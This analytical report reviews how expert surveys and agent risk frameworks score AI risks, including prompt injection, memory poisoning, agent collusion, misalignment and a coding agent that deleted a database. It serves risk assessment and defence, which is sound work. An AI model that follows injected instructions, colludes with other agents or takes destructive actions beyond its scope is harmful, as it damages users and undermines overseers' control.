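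Mean severity is the average of the five levels, numbered 1 to 5 and weighted by the points that panellists gave them. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with 20% of its points on negligible, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic scores 2.55. This average treats the steps between levels as equal, though they differ greatly in size. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 50 people, and another has an even chance of killing nobody or 1.5 million. Both score 3, but the expected deaths are 50 and 750,000. For anyone who cares mainly about very large harms, the catastrophe column is more informative than the mean.

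The panel's one-in-five chance of catastrophe includes financial losses and the collapse of democratic norms as well as mass deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described it more narrowly, as the chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". A catastrophe can also build up over several years. One panellist thought it would be extremely hard to keep the damage from biased AI below $20 billion a year, and five years at that level would reach the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

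The estimates for individual risks also can't be combined into an overall probability of catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because the same event could count under several risks and they never asked for a combined probability.

### Where agent failures fall in the ranking

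The catalogue wasn't designed around agents, so agent failures are spread over several categories. Prompt injection fits best under security vulnerabilities, and compounding errors under lack of capability or robustness. An agent that acts outside its authorised scope might count as misaligned, which means acting against the goals of its designers or users. Conflict, collusion and cascading failures between agents fall under a separate category, multi-agent risks, in which 109 panellists claimed expertise.

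Saeri and colleagues put misalignment at about 17% under business as usual and 9% with pragmatic mitigations. They don't discuss the figure for multi-agent risks separately, but with mitigations it falls between 5% and 10%, because every risk stayed above 5% and multi-agent risks were not among the five that stayed above 10%. Security vulnerabilities and lack of robustness are in the same range. Since nearly all agent failures fall within it, the range doesn't much help a team choose among them.

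The band may also understate multi-agent risks. One panellist called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". If a thousand agents coordinated a cyberattack, a panellist could reasonably count the damage under weapons and cyberattacks rather than multi-agent risks. The catalogue assigns each documented risk to its best-fitting category, which simplifies the ratings but obscures a cause that contributes to risks in several categories.

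Another panellist feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting agents, lose track of what the whole system was doing, and be unable to switch it off to find the fault. This person worried most about the loss of human agency and saw multi-agent systems as a likely cause. Work on multi-agent failures might therefore reduce several of the risks the panel ranked higher. The ratings can't show by how much, because nobody asked the panel how one risk contributes to another.

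### How far to trust the probabilities

There are good reasons to doubt the estimate of a one-in-five chance of catastrophe within five years. People who agree to answer a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. Saeri and colleagues could track responses for two of their four recruitment channels, where 163 of 826 invited experts (about 20%) took part. Another channel was a public form where people could nominate themselves. Of the panellists whose region is known, 79% were in Europe or North America.

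Panellists then rated only their own subjects. Somebody who has spent years studying AI-designed weapons knows more about them than most people, but may have chosen the subject out of fear and so overestimate the risk. If this bias were equally strong in every field, the probabilities would all be too high but their order wouldn't change, whereas a stronger bias among weapons specialists than among privacy specialists could place weapons too high in the ranking.

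In one question, all the panellists could choose from all 24 risks, naming up to three that concerned them most, so their answers offer a partial check. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists.

| Risk | Panellists who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
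| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Three of the five most severe risks reappear here, so specialists' fears about their own fields can't fully explain the severity ranking. But overreliance on AI came eighth in this list and twentieth by severity. That gap could come from bias in the specialists' ratings, or from concerns that the severity scale doesn't capture.

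The averages also hide disagreement. Suppose 80 of 100 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and the other 20 put it at 85%. The average is 21%, close to the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities, but none of the experts gave an estimate near it. Saeri and colleagues report that their panellists disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities. The 95% intervals don't solve this problem, because they indicate roughly how much the average would change with a different sample of similar experts. They also can't correct for a worry that all those experts share.

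Forecasting tournaments that include people with a record of accurate predictions have produced far lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite figures of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The panel's estimate of 21.5% is about sixty times the highest of these. But one of the tournaments defined a catastrophe as roughly 800 million deaths, while the panel's definition required only a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. This difference must explain much of the gap, but it is hard to say how much.

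Saeri and colleagues offer two further replies. They chose specialists because generalist forecasters lack the technical knowledge to tell 24 risks apart. They also say that the panel's estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, and cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. The first reply is a reasonable defence of the ranking but a weaker one of the probabilities, because knowing a subject well is different from being good at forecasting. Saeri and colleagues accept that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than good forecasters do. As for the second reply, a factor of ten is a wide margin. If the panel's 21.5% were ten times too high, the correct figure would be about 2%. The Metaculus question also has a much lower threshold for deaths than the panel's scale.

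A 2% chance of a catastrophe within five years would still justify a good deal of safety work. Saeri and colleagues note that a 10% chance would be intolerable under many risk governance frameworks, and that a much smaller one might not be acceptable either. The case for acting on AI risk therefore holds even if the panel is poorly calibrated, but the survey is too weak to rank two risks only a few percentage points apart, because that ranking does depend on calibration.

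The answers are also about a year old. One panellist expected that by 2030 models would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. The best agents can already finish some benchmark tasks that take a person about a working week, though not reliably. The panel might well have given different estimates if it had known this.

### Harm avoided and money spent

The difference between the panel's two scenarios seems to measure how tractable each risk is. With pragmatic mitigations, the probability fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, 10 for competitive dynamics and 8 for misalignment. As a share of the original probability, the drop was about 58% for competitive dynamics but only about 39% for power centralisation. One panellist said power centralisation persists because the organisations that develop AI are often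 the best placed to profit from it.

Saeri and colleagues don't treat these falls as estimates of how tractable each risk is. The panel may have thought that the risks with the largest falls were easier to reduce. Measures against them may also have been under way already, or these risks may have had further to fall because they started higher. The scenario doesn't specify what the measures would cost, so a large fall could be cheap or very expensive to achieve. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't ask which measures would work.

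O'Brien and colleagues included tractability in their score. They multiplied an area's importance by its tractability to get its promise, with a maximum of 25. To measure tractability, they asked what $10 million over two years could achieve. A less important area can therefore rank higher if the money would do more there. For example, an area that scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability has a promise of 10, while one that scores 3.5 and 4 has a promise of 14.

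All the multi-agent research areas in the survey ranked in the top 30 of 105. This is compatible with multi-agent risks ranking lower in the Delphi study. If few people have worked on how groups of agents fail, some easy experiments are probably still undone, and a modest grant could pay for them. The same grant might add little in a field with hundreds of researchers, even if the harm at stake is larger. Work in one research area can also reduce several risks that the Delphi panel would have rated separately. For example, a method for monitoring conversations between agents could reduce fraud, cyberattacks and accidents.

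This ranking covers 105 areas but draws on only 53 people, so either few specialists judged each area or many people judged areas outside their speciality. Researchers also have an incentive to say that money for their own field would be well spent. The top 30 is better read as a list of areas worth a closer look than as an exact order.

Experts rated eight areas as important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. A funder with that budget would be right to look elsewhere first, but an area can score low on tractability for several reasons. The work may need $100 million, in which case it needs a government or a large company. There may be no good ideas yet, in which case a few small exploratory projects make more sense than a large programme. Or the work may take longer than two years. An expert could fairly give such work a low score, but its long lead time is a reason to start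 early, and a funder who followed the score alone could keep putting it off.

### Neither survey measured urgency

The Delphi question covered harms only up to 2030. Saeri and colleagues chose five years so that panellists could reason from visible trends, and they thought a horizon of 10 to 15 years would add uncertainty without making the answers clearly more useful. That is sensible for getting good estimates, but it excludes later harms. For example, one panellist expected the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer to cause little serious harm for five to ten years, but thought catastrophically bad decisions about it were reasonably likely in the 2030s. A score for 2025 to 2030 leaves out most of that worry, even if people would have to start preparing this decade.

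Two risks with the same score over the five years can need quite different schedules. In a hypothetical case, two harms each have a 10% chance of happening between late 2025 and late 2030, and a defence against either takes three years to build. The first harm is equally likely in every year, at 2 percentage points a year, while the second can happen only in the final year.

| Work starts | Defence ready | Risk still ahead, harm spread evenly | Risk still ahead, harm in the final year |
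|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Late 2028 | 4 points | 10 points |
| Late 2026 | Late 2029 | 2 points | 10 points |
| Late 2027 | Late 2030 | 0 points | 0 points |

Waiting a year halves the value of the first defence but doesn't reduce the value of the second. Waiting two years makes both useless. The panel's answers can't be used to distinguish between these cases, because they give only a total for five years, with no breakdown by year.

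Some panellists brought timing in anyway when they explained their top three concerns. One chose biased decisions, misinformation and fraud because they were already happening and getting worse. Another left out risks that seemed likely to be dealt with soon, and picked ones that would be hard to prevent and impossible to reverse. The panellist who worried about losing track of millions of agents expected the loss of human agency to be neglected over the next five years, and thought the best chances to avoid the worst outcomes might all fall within that time. This last reason comes closest to an argument for starting work now, because it concerns what people lose by waiting, but a count of top-three choices gives it the same weight as the others.

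The two years in O'Brien and colleagues' survey are a period for spending money, so they don't provide the missing date either. An area that scores high for promise may be just as promising in 2028. Turning the two surveys into a schedule would require estimates of when each harm is likely to arrive and how long a defence against it would take, and those would be at least as uncertain as the experts' estimates.

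### Which risks receive little work

MIT researchers have analysed how more than 1,000 laws, standards, policies and other governance documents cover AI risks, according to MIT Sloan, the university's business school. Multi-agent risks are among the subjects covered least, which is a rough sign that lawmakers and standards bodies are neglecting them.

Counting documents is a crude way to measure work. A rule requiring companies to keep logs would help investigators with multi-agent failures even if it didn't mention them, and a risk may appear in hundreds of policies that nobody enforces. Governments may also have good reason to hold off on regulating failures that few people have seen in deployed systems. Still, the low coverage is consistent with Hammond and colleagues' argument that the subject is neglected, and it is a different kind of evidence. MIT's researchers plan to examine the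 public documents of AI developers and large companies next, to see whether their responses are in proportion to the experts' concern.

The Delphi study suggests why neglect might last. Across nearly all the risks, panellists rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable, but gave the public little responsibility for addressing them. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated developers as only moderately to highly vulnerable, mostly to lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage. Saeri and colleagues conclude that developers who slow down for safety put themselves at a disadvantage, while much of the benefit goes to others.

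Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies' agents cause a harm together. Panellists disagreed, for example, about the role of infrastructure providers, the companies that supply computing power, networks and data. One panellist thought they had a high responsibility for multi-agent risks, because many agents' requests pass through their services. The panellist also thought they could ensure that every sensitive request carries proof of its origin. Saeri and colleagues regard this as a dispute about values, which more data wouldn't settle. While it continues, each company can plausibly leave the work of preventing these harms to another.

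Research funders can fill part of this gap, since they don't have to wait for a company to accept responsibility. The Cooperative AI Foundation, the charity that published Hammond and colleagues' report, exists to fund research on cooperation between AI systems. Its grants add to the work on multi-agent risks, but they are weak evidence that these risks are more pressing than others, because it would hardly fund anything else. Grants from a funder with a wider remit, such as the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, are stronger evidence, because multi-agent research has to compete with other safety work for the money. Even these grants may reflect the quality of the proposals received as much as a judgement about risk.

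Work on multi-agent risks looks highly promising, and governance documents cover these risks thinly. That is a fairly good case for giving the next research grant to multi-agent work, even though the Delphi panel judged other dangers to be larger. The case for moving people to it from weapons or dangerous capabilities work is much weaker, because the surveys don't show how much those fields would lose.

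## How organisations and product teams score agent risks

The expert surveys asked about AI risks in general, but a company about to release an agent needs to know what could go wrong with that product and what its engineers should fix first. Companies usually score each risk for likelihood and for impact, meaning the harm it would do to the company or its users, and work on the risks with high scores. An advantage of this method is that a colleague can check the reasoning behind each score. But the scores normally describe the product as it is today, and if a defence takes a year and a half to build, the product and its attackers will have changed by the time it is ready.

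### Scoring one agent, step by step

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, which is meant for central teams that oversee many agents at once. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The paper's main worked example is a hypothetical agent called Researcher, which takes a user's question, plans the research, searches the web and writes a report.

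The team starts by listing what the agent, Researcher, can do. It can make plans, converse and search the internet, but can't run code or make payments. Khoo and colleagues list abilities instead of individual tools because many tools do the same job, and separate rules for each would soon be out of date.

Next, the team checks a shared register for the risks that come with those abilities and with the agent's parts and design. Each entry lists where the risk comes from, how the failure happens and what harm follows. The failure may come from the agent's own mistake, an outsider's manipulation or a broken tool. Khoo and colleagues count 38 risks that apply to Researcher.

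The team then scores each risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5. Impact depends heavily on what the agent is used for. An invented fact may be tolerable in marketing copy but not in legal work. Likelihood depends on how easily someone could reproduce the failure, how much access an attacker would need, and how good the organisation's security already is. Prompt injection through a malicious website, for example, scores 4 for impact because a manipulated agent can do harm beyond the system itself and damage the company's reputation. It scores 5 for likelihood because there are several real cases and the attacker needs no access to the system.

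Finally, the company sets a minimum for each score. In the example, a risk needs at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so prompt injection passes easily. Ten risks pass according to the main text, but only nine according to the appendix with the detailed reasoning. Each of these risks has recommended controls that reduce its likelihood or impact. To guard against malicious websites, the team would filter web content before the model reads it, use a structured search service instead of copying whole pages, and add a detector for injected instructions. Some controls in the framework are compulsory, some can be adapted, and others are only for high-risk systems. The team also has to judge the remaining risk, since a detector trained on old attacks may miss a new one.

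A more cautious company can lower the minimum scores at which a risk needs controls. Khoo and colleagues do this for a second hypothetical agent, which writes web applications and installs them on a test server. With a minimum of 3 for both impact and likelihood, 25 of its 48 risks need controls. One of these is that the agent deletes a database. This risk scores only 3 for impact because no customer uses the test version, but 4 for likelihood because a coding agent from the company Replit had already deleted one.

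The framework shows why a team is working on one risk and not another. Khoo and colleagues haven't yet evaluated it empirically, so it is unknown whether teams that use it have fewer failures.

### How evidence becomes a likelihood score

Likelihood is the harder score to justify for a failure that nobody has seen. One risk for Researcher, a research agent, is that a failure can't be audited because records of the agent's decisions are missing. Khoo and colleagues call this "possible in theory", say it has no demonstrated failures for this agent, and give it 2 out of 5 for likelihood. But they don't treat every undemonstrated failure the same way.

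| Failure in the Researcher example | Evidence | Likelihood | Impact | Needs controls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can audit a failure because records are missing | Possible in theory, no demonstrated case for this agent | 2 | 2 | No |
| The agent reproduces copyrighted text | Shown for language models, but not for web search agents | 2 | 3 | No |
| The agent reveals personal information | Shown for language models, but not for agents | 3 | 2 | No |
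| The agent writes controversial content | Not systematically demonstrated, but easy to do | 4 | 3 | Yes |

The second and third failures have almost the same kind of evidence but different scores. The fourth passes without a systematic demonstration because it is obvious how to make it happen. The score of 2 for a theoretical failure is therefore a judgement made in a single example, and another assessor could reasonably have chosen 3.

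The rule also didn't change the outcome for the missing records, which would have been dropped for low impact even with a likelihood of 5. It did keep the copyright risk off the list, because that risk had a high enough impact but hadn't been demonstrated on agents.

Some high scores also come from reasoning about the design. Khoo and colleagues give errors that spread between agents in Researcher a likelihood of 4, because each agent passes its work to the next and none has to check what it receives. A score for current risk can therefore include a failure that nobody has yet recorded in the product, as long as its cause is already there.

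Test results alone don't establish how likely harm is either. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by Zhan and colleagues with 1,054 prompt injection cases, in which an agent based on GPT-4 fell for the attack about one time in four. GPT-4 is an old model, but such figures are still hard to interpret. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, each with a one-in-four chance, at least one will succeed about 94% of the time. If nobody attacks, the rate of harm is zero. The likelihood score therefore depends on how many people will try, and that number may grow once the agent handles something worth stealing, even if the agent doesn't change.

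### What multiplication hides

Many organisations multiply likelihood by impact to get a score out of 25. Khoo and colleagues use that formula when they summarise their framework, but in the Researcher example they apply the two minimums separately instead of multiplying.

Multiplying likelihood by impact gives an expected loss only if the points on each scale are evenly spaced amounts. Suppose instead that each step up either scale is a tenfold increase, so that impact runs from $1,000 at level 1 to $10 million at level 5, and likelihood from a yearly chance of 0.01% at level 1 to near certainty at level 5. A risk with likelihood 1 and impact 5 then has an expected loss of $1,000 a year and scores 5. A risk with likelihood 3 and impact 2 has an expected loss of $100 a year and scores 6, so it ranks higher although its expected loss is a tenth as large. On scales like these, adding the two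 scores would rank risks in order of expected loss.

Separate minimums avoid this error, but those for Researcher exclude any risk with a likelihood of 3 or less, however severe. A risk with impact 3 and likelihood 4 needs controls, while one with impact 5 and likelihood 3 doesn't, although its product is higher (15 compared with 12). That may be sensible for a tool that writes reports for a person to check, but a company that copied those minimums for an agent with access to customers' bank accounts could miss the worst outcomes. It should at least manually review every risk with an impact of 5.

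Scores also can't reflect increases in likelihood beyond the top of the scale. Prompt injection already has a likelihood of 5, so its score would stay the same if attacks became three times as common, and a team that watches only the scores would miss the increase.

### How other frameworks rank the same failures

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies rank risks by both impact and exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could use a weakness. Its priority table, however, sorts risks only by impact. Prompt injection, invented facts and poor choice of tools are listed as low impact. Memory poisoning, in which false information enters an agent's stored notes, is medium. Collusion between agents and the takeover of an agent's permissions are high. Most of the authors work at the chip company NVIDIA,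 and the others work at Lakera, an AI security company.

Ghosh and colleagues put prompt injection in the lowest group, which is odd because their paper also describes an agent that reads a hidden instruction on a web page and transfers its user's money. They probably rate a risk at the component where it starts and treat the later damage as a separate risk to the whole system. They say that some low-impact risks are still important to measure. But without exploitability scores to correct the order, a team that used the table as a work list would leave the easiest way into its agent until last.

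The best-known list is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners helped prepare it, according to OWASP (2025). The entries run from agent goal hijack, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, to rogue agents, which depart from their purpose on their own or after an attack.

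*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), gives no rule for the order of the risks, though the numbering suggests a ranking. It describes thousands of comments and a review board with members from an American standards agency, research institutes and technology companies. In a set of slides, *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) says one of the list's goals is to combine real incidents with expert views, but he doesn't explain how much weight each received.

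Incidents alone don't explain the order. The launch post includes a real incident or exploit for six of the ten entries, in positions 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10. It includes none for misused credentials (3), insecure messages between agents (7), cascading failures (8) or the exploitation of people's trust in agents (9). The slides illustrate those four with scenarios. In one, a security agent mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack, and the agents that rely on it shut down the company's own network. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the listed risks "are not theoretical", a claim that is better supported for some entries than for others.

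A team can still use the ten entries to check whether it has missed a risk, but it shouldn't assume that the third is more pressing than the eighth for its own product. Researcher, for example, has no restricted resources to reach, so excessive permissions are a minor risk for it, while errors that pass from one of its agents to the next could ruin every report.

Syed and colleagues rate twelve agent failures by how far the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether someone would notice in time. They rate five failures critical and seven high, and call the ratings illustrative. Because nothing is rated below high, the ratings give a team little help in deciding which failures to address first. The questions about reversal and detection are more useful, and a simple impact score can easily leave them out.

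The four sets of ratings disagree widely about some of the same failures.

| Failure | Khoo and colleagues, for Researcher | Ghosh and colleagues | OWASP | Syed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Impact 4, likelihood 5 | Low impact | First, as a cause of goal hijack | Critical if the agent runs an attacker's code |
| Cascading failures | Impact 4, likelihood 4 | No separate entry | Eighth | Critical |
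| Collusion between agents | No separate entry | High impact | Tenth, among other rogue behaviour | No separate entry |

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the ratings cover different things. Khoo and colleagues scored one imaginary product, while the others considered agents in general. But a company could move prompt injection from the top of its list to the bottom by changing frameworks, so the choice of framework needs as much justification as the scores.

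None of the four gives a separate score for how a risk will change, or for how long its defence will take to build.

### Scoring a risk at the date its defence is ready

An invented example shows what goes wrong without those two pieces of information. Risk A has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 2, so it scores 10, and it isn't changing. Risk B has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 4, so it scores 8, but its likelihood rises by one step every six months, perhaps because agents are becoming reliable at a new kind of task. A defence against either risk would take 18 months to put in place.

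| Months from now | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| 6 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| 12 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| 18 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

The score at the ready date, when a defence comes into use, is a better guide to the defence's value than today's score. Today's scores would lead a team to start with A, but neither defence will take effect for 18 months, and by then B will score twice as high as A.

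Lead times still matter. Suppose each point stands for $1,000 of expected loss a month, each defence stops its risk completely, and the team can build only one at a time. The total loss until both defences are in use depends on which one the team builds first.

| Lead times | Loss if the team starts with A | Loss if the team starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months for each | $756,000 | $576,000 |
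| 3 months for A, 18 months for B | $306,000 | $426,000 |

With equal lead times, starting with B saves $180,000. If A's defence takes only three months, the team should build it first and then B's, because delaying B by three months costs less than leaving A open for another 18. So a high score at the ready date is a reason to start soon, but a quick fix for a present problem can still come first. The team should not let a series of quick fixes, each justified by today's scores, keep it from starting B's defence during the next 18 months.

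Frequent rescoring helps less than one might expect. A team that reviews its scores every six months will see B overtake A at the first review. If it starts on B then, the defence will be ready at month 24 instead of month 18, and the delay will cost $120,000. Whether waiting is worth that much depends on how sure the team was at the start that B's score would rise.

### The case for scoring the present

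B's steady rise was an assumption, and real teams don't know how likelihoods will change. If B had stayed at 8, the team that started with B would have spent 18 months on the smaller risk.

Forecasts are also easy to abuse. Suppose B's score will either rise to 20 by the ready date or stay at 8. Its expected score is then higher than A's 10 if the chance of a rise is more than one in six. Almost anyone can argue that a bad development has a one-in-six chance, and a team that accepted such arguments freely would soon rank dozens of imagined risks above the failures its customers report every day. An engineer who wanted to work on an interesting problem, or a security firm with a product to sell, could keep supplying such risks for as long as the team accepted them.

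Scores for current risks can be checked because they need evidence. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping a risk in the register only if academic research or an industry case supports it. A reviewer can then look up that evidence and disagree with the score. A claim about what attackers will be able to do in 18 months is much harder to check, and two teams that make such claims about the same agent may get very different answers.

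Teams also have a practical reason to concentrate on today's product. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an update to an agent's model, tools or code can make a risk assessment obsolete soon after a team completes it. A forecast based on that assessment is even less reliable. They propose continual testing in a sealed copy of the system, where one AI agent attacks the product at many points and another records which attacks get through. The developers then add defences where the product was weakest, and repeat the tests as it changes. The researchers released records of 10,796 runs from a case study of NVIDIA's research assistant. This approach can reveal a new weakness early, but developers still have to build the defence afterwards, so it works best for problems they can fix quickly.

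The argument against speculation is strongest for changes outside the company, such as new model abilities or new criminal habits, and much weaker for changes the company has planned. In the Researcher example, Khoo and colleagues give excessive permissions a 1 for both impact and likelihood because the agent can't reach any restricted files. If the company plans to connect the agent to the staff database next spring, both scores will rise then. The company can score that future risk now without forecasting anything. Waiting until the connection is live would leave the database exposed while engineers build the controls.

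A reasonable compromise is to keep two scores, one for today and one for the ready date. The first follows the usual rules of evidence. For the second, the team has to write down what it expects to change, why, and what early sign would confirm it. A planned product change can justify full work on a defence straight away. An outside trend supported by some measurements might justify a small project, such as a test environment or a prototype. A pure guess should stay in the register, with a named person watching for the early sign. Developers of the most capable models use a more formal version, in which work starts when a model reaches an agreed level of ability.

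Even measured trends are hard to convert into scores. Agents can complete much longer tasks than they could a year ago, but no one has shown how many points that adds to the likelihood of a particular failure on a five-point scale. The second score will always be rougher than the first, but it is still better than assuming that nothing will change, which is usually a poor forecast for agents.

### What developers at IBM do

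Published frameworks offer teams ways to set priorities. To find out how teams set them in practice, Lee and colleagues asked their 35 IBM developers to rank risks. Each developer completed a questionnaire about an agent they had worked on, chose the three principles, such as privacy or fairness, that concerned them most for that product, and rated how relevant the related risks were. The researchers then picked five of the relevant risks at random, and the developer ranked them and explained the order.

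The developers ranked different sets of risks for different products, so their answers can't be combined into a general top five, but their reasons are useful.

| Consideration that raised a risk's priority | Developers who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Quality of the agent's work: accuracy, consistency, speed and cost | 14 |
| Adoption by users: trust and ease of use | 13 |
| Serious failures once the agent is in live use | 12 |
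| Legal or financial penalties for breaking regulations | 11 |
| Clients' concerns and current business priorities | 9 |

Developers could give more than one reason, and the counts are too close for their order to mean much. But every reason in the table is about impact, mostly on the product or the company. Harm to outsiders would move up such a list mainly when a regulator or a client made it the company's problem.

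Regulations often take effect on a known date, so a team can count back from it to decide when to begin work. Teams rarely know when an attack or a loss of users' trust will happen, so legal duties may be easier to schedule than risks that are just as large.

Developers judged likelihood mostly by how confident they were in the existing system. Fourteen considered how robust their models, tools and overall design were, and thirteen looked at how data moved through the product and what already protected it. One developer ranked the risk of incorrect tool calls low because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models". That may have been true of the product at the time, but the team would need to check again whenever it added a tool or gave the agent longer tasks.

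Many of the developers had little evidence on which to base a likelihood score. Ten said they struggled to assess the risks of their agents. One who worked on a legal agent saw almost no way to tell whether an answer was correct. Another had too few examples from the client to test on. A third said that controlled tests miss unexpected things that happen in live use. If these developers had to fill in a five-point scale, some of their scores would be guesses that looked more reliable than they were.

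One developer cited timing directly, giving a low priority to the risk that an agent would exploit its users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now." OWASP ranks a closely related risk ninth, in which attackers exploit people's trust in an agent to get harmful actions approved. The developer's explanation covers when the risk will matter but not how long the defence will take. Putting it off may have been right if the product had few users and the team could add a warning or an approval step within weeks. But later might be too late if the team had to redesign how people approve the agent's actions.

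However, Lee and colleagues report that developers ranked a risk higher when they didn't understand well how to prevent it, and lower when it had an easy fix. One developer ranked leaks of confidential data high because an agent can leak information in many unpredictable ways and nobody fully knows how to stop it.

This is the reverse of the research survey by O'Brien and colleagues, where low tractability reduced an area's score. Both approaches can make sense. A funder with a fixed budget wants the money to achieve the most, so a problem with no promising solution ranks low. A product team has to solve the problem before release or drop the feature, so it should begin with the part that may take longest. Not knowing how to fix a problem suggests a long lead time, which the developers may have been allowing for without calling it that. The evidence is thin, though. Nine developers discussed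 how hard a fix would be, and Lee and colleagues don't say how many of them raised a risk's priority for that reason.

Ranking a risk highly also didn't guarantee that a team would address it. Outside the ranking task, 22 of the 35 said that safeguards added engineering costs, 12 described a trade-off with the agent's performance, and nine had put off safeguards because of time pressure. Fifteen described risks in parts of the system that other teams had built or that they thought were someone else's job. In one case, another team's tool had a security flaw that the team didn't consider a priority, so the developers who depended on the tool had to work around it. A score for each product would have missed this problem, because the team exposed to the risk and the team able to fix it kept separate lists.

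The sample limits how far these findings apply. All 35 developers worked at one company, which already had an AI ethics board and its own software for overseeing AI. A start-up that sells to consumers might care less about regulation and more about speed. Lee and colleagues also recruited only people who had already worked on agent risks, so the participants were probably more aware of them than most developers. Teams without that experience may look even less far ahead. The findings also rely on the developers' descriptions of their own behaviour, which Lee and colleagues didn't check against what the teams built.

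## Failures predicted in theory and produced in experiments

A failure that nobody has demonstrated on a real agent usually gets a low likelihood score, even if the argument for it is strong. Experiments can supply evidence before anyone gets hurt. Researchers place agents in a simulated or closed setting where a theory predicts failure and count how often they fail, and other people can repeat the test. But because the researchers chose the setting, a funder or a product team still has to judge how much of the behaviour would appear in real use.

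### Why agents that pass their tests can fail together

Developers mostly build and test AI systems one at a time. Hammond and colleagues, who divide multi-agent failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, argue that this isn't enough. Obedient agents can still come into conflict, like the assistants that crashed the ticket site. An error rate that does little harm in one agent can do a lot of harm when other agents build on that agent's output. A group may also have abilities or goals that none of its members has, and examining the members separately wouldn't reveal them.

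Testing every combination of agents isn't practical. Thirty agents form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and the results may change whenever a developer updates an agent. Testers therefore need some idea of which combinations are dangerous. Hammond and colleagues describe seven risk factors that can lead to these failures largely regardless of the agents' goals. The examples in the table are invented.

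| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent has information that another lacks | The plumber's agent knows the job took an hour, but the customer's assistant doesn't |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or their connections changes the whole group | An update to one popular model alters how thousands of assistants read invoices |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours unwanted behaviour | Firms keep the sales agents that sell most, including those that mislead customers |
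| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop | Two shops' agents each price slightly above the other until a book costs $1 million |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can't get out of bad ones | A buyer's agent won't pay a deposit because it can't verify the seller |
| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that its members lack | Several agents each do a harmless part of a harmful task |
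| Multi-agent security | Interaction opens new routes for attack | A hijacked agent passes false instructions to agents that accept its messages |

Most groups of agents have several of these factors, so a team can't tell from the list alone what to fix first. The list is more useful as a source of testable predictions.

### How the threat of a price war keeps prices high

Economists have worked out a precise condition for collusion without any agreement. Suppose *n* sellers offer identical products at the same cost, and every customer buys from the cheapest. If all the sellers charge what a monopolist would, each earns *M*/*n* per period, where *M* is the monopoly profit. A seller who cuts the price by a cent wins all the customers and earns almost *M* for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again.

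Whether cutting the price is worth it depends on how much the seller values future profit. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit next period. Keeping the price high is worth *M*/*n* × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals *M* / (*n*(1 − δ)). Cutting it is worth *M*. The seller has no reason to cut if *M* / (*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ *M*, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

| Number of sellers | Smallest δ that sustains the high price |
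|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

With two sellers, each must value next period's profit at least half as much as this period's. With five, each must value it at least 80% as much, because a seller with a fifth of the market gains more by taking all of it than a seller with half does.

Frequent price changes make the condition very easy to meet. A firm that discounts the future by 10% a year values tomorrow's profit at about 0.9997 of today's. By the formula, that is enough to sustain high prices among more than 3,000 sellers who reprice daily. Nobody expects a cartel that large, so other obstacles must matter more than impatience. The sellers have to settle on a price without talking, notice quickly when somebody undercuts it, and expect the others to retaliate. Competition is also stable, because when everyone prices at cost, no seller gains by raising its price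 alone. The theory shows that high prices are possible, but only an experiment can show whether pricing agents arrive at them.

### Pricing experiments with language models

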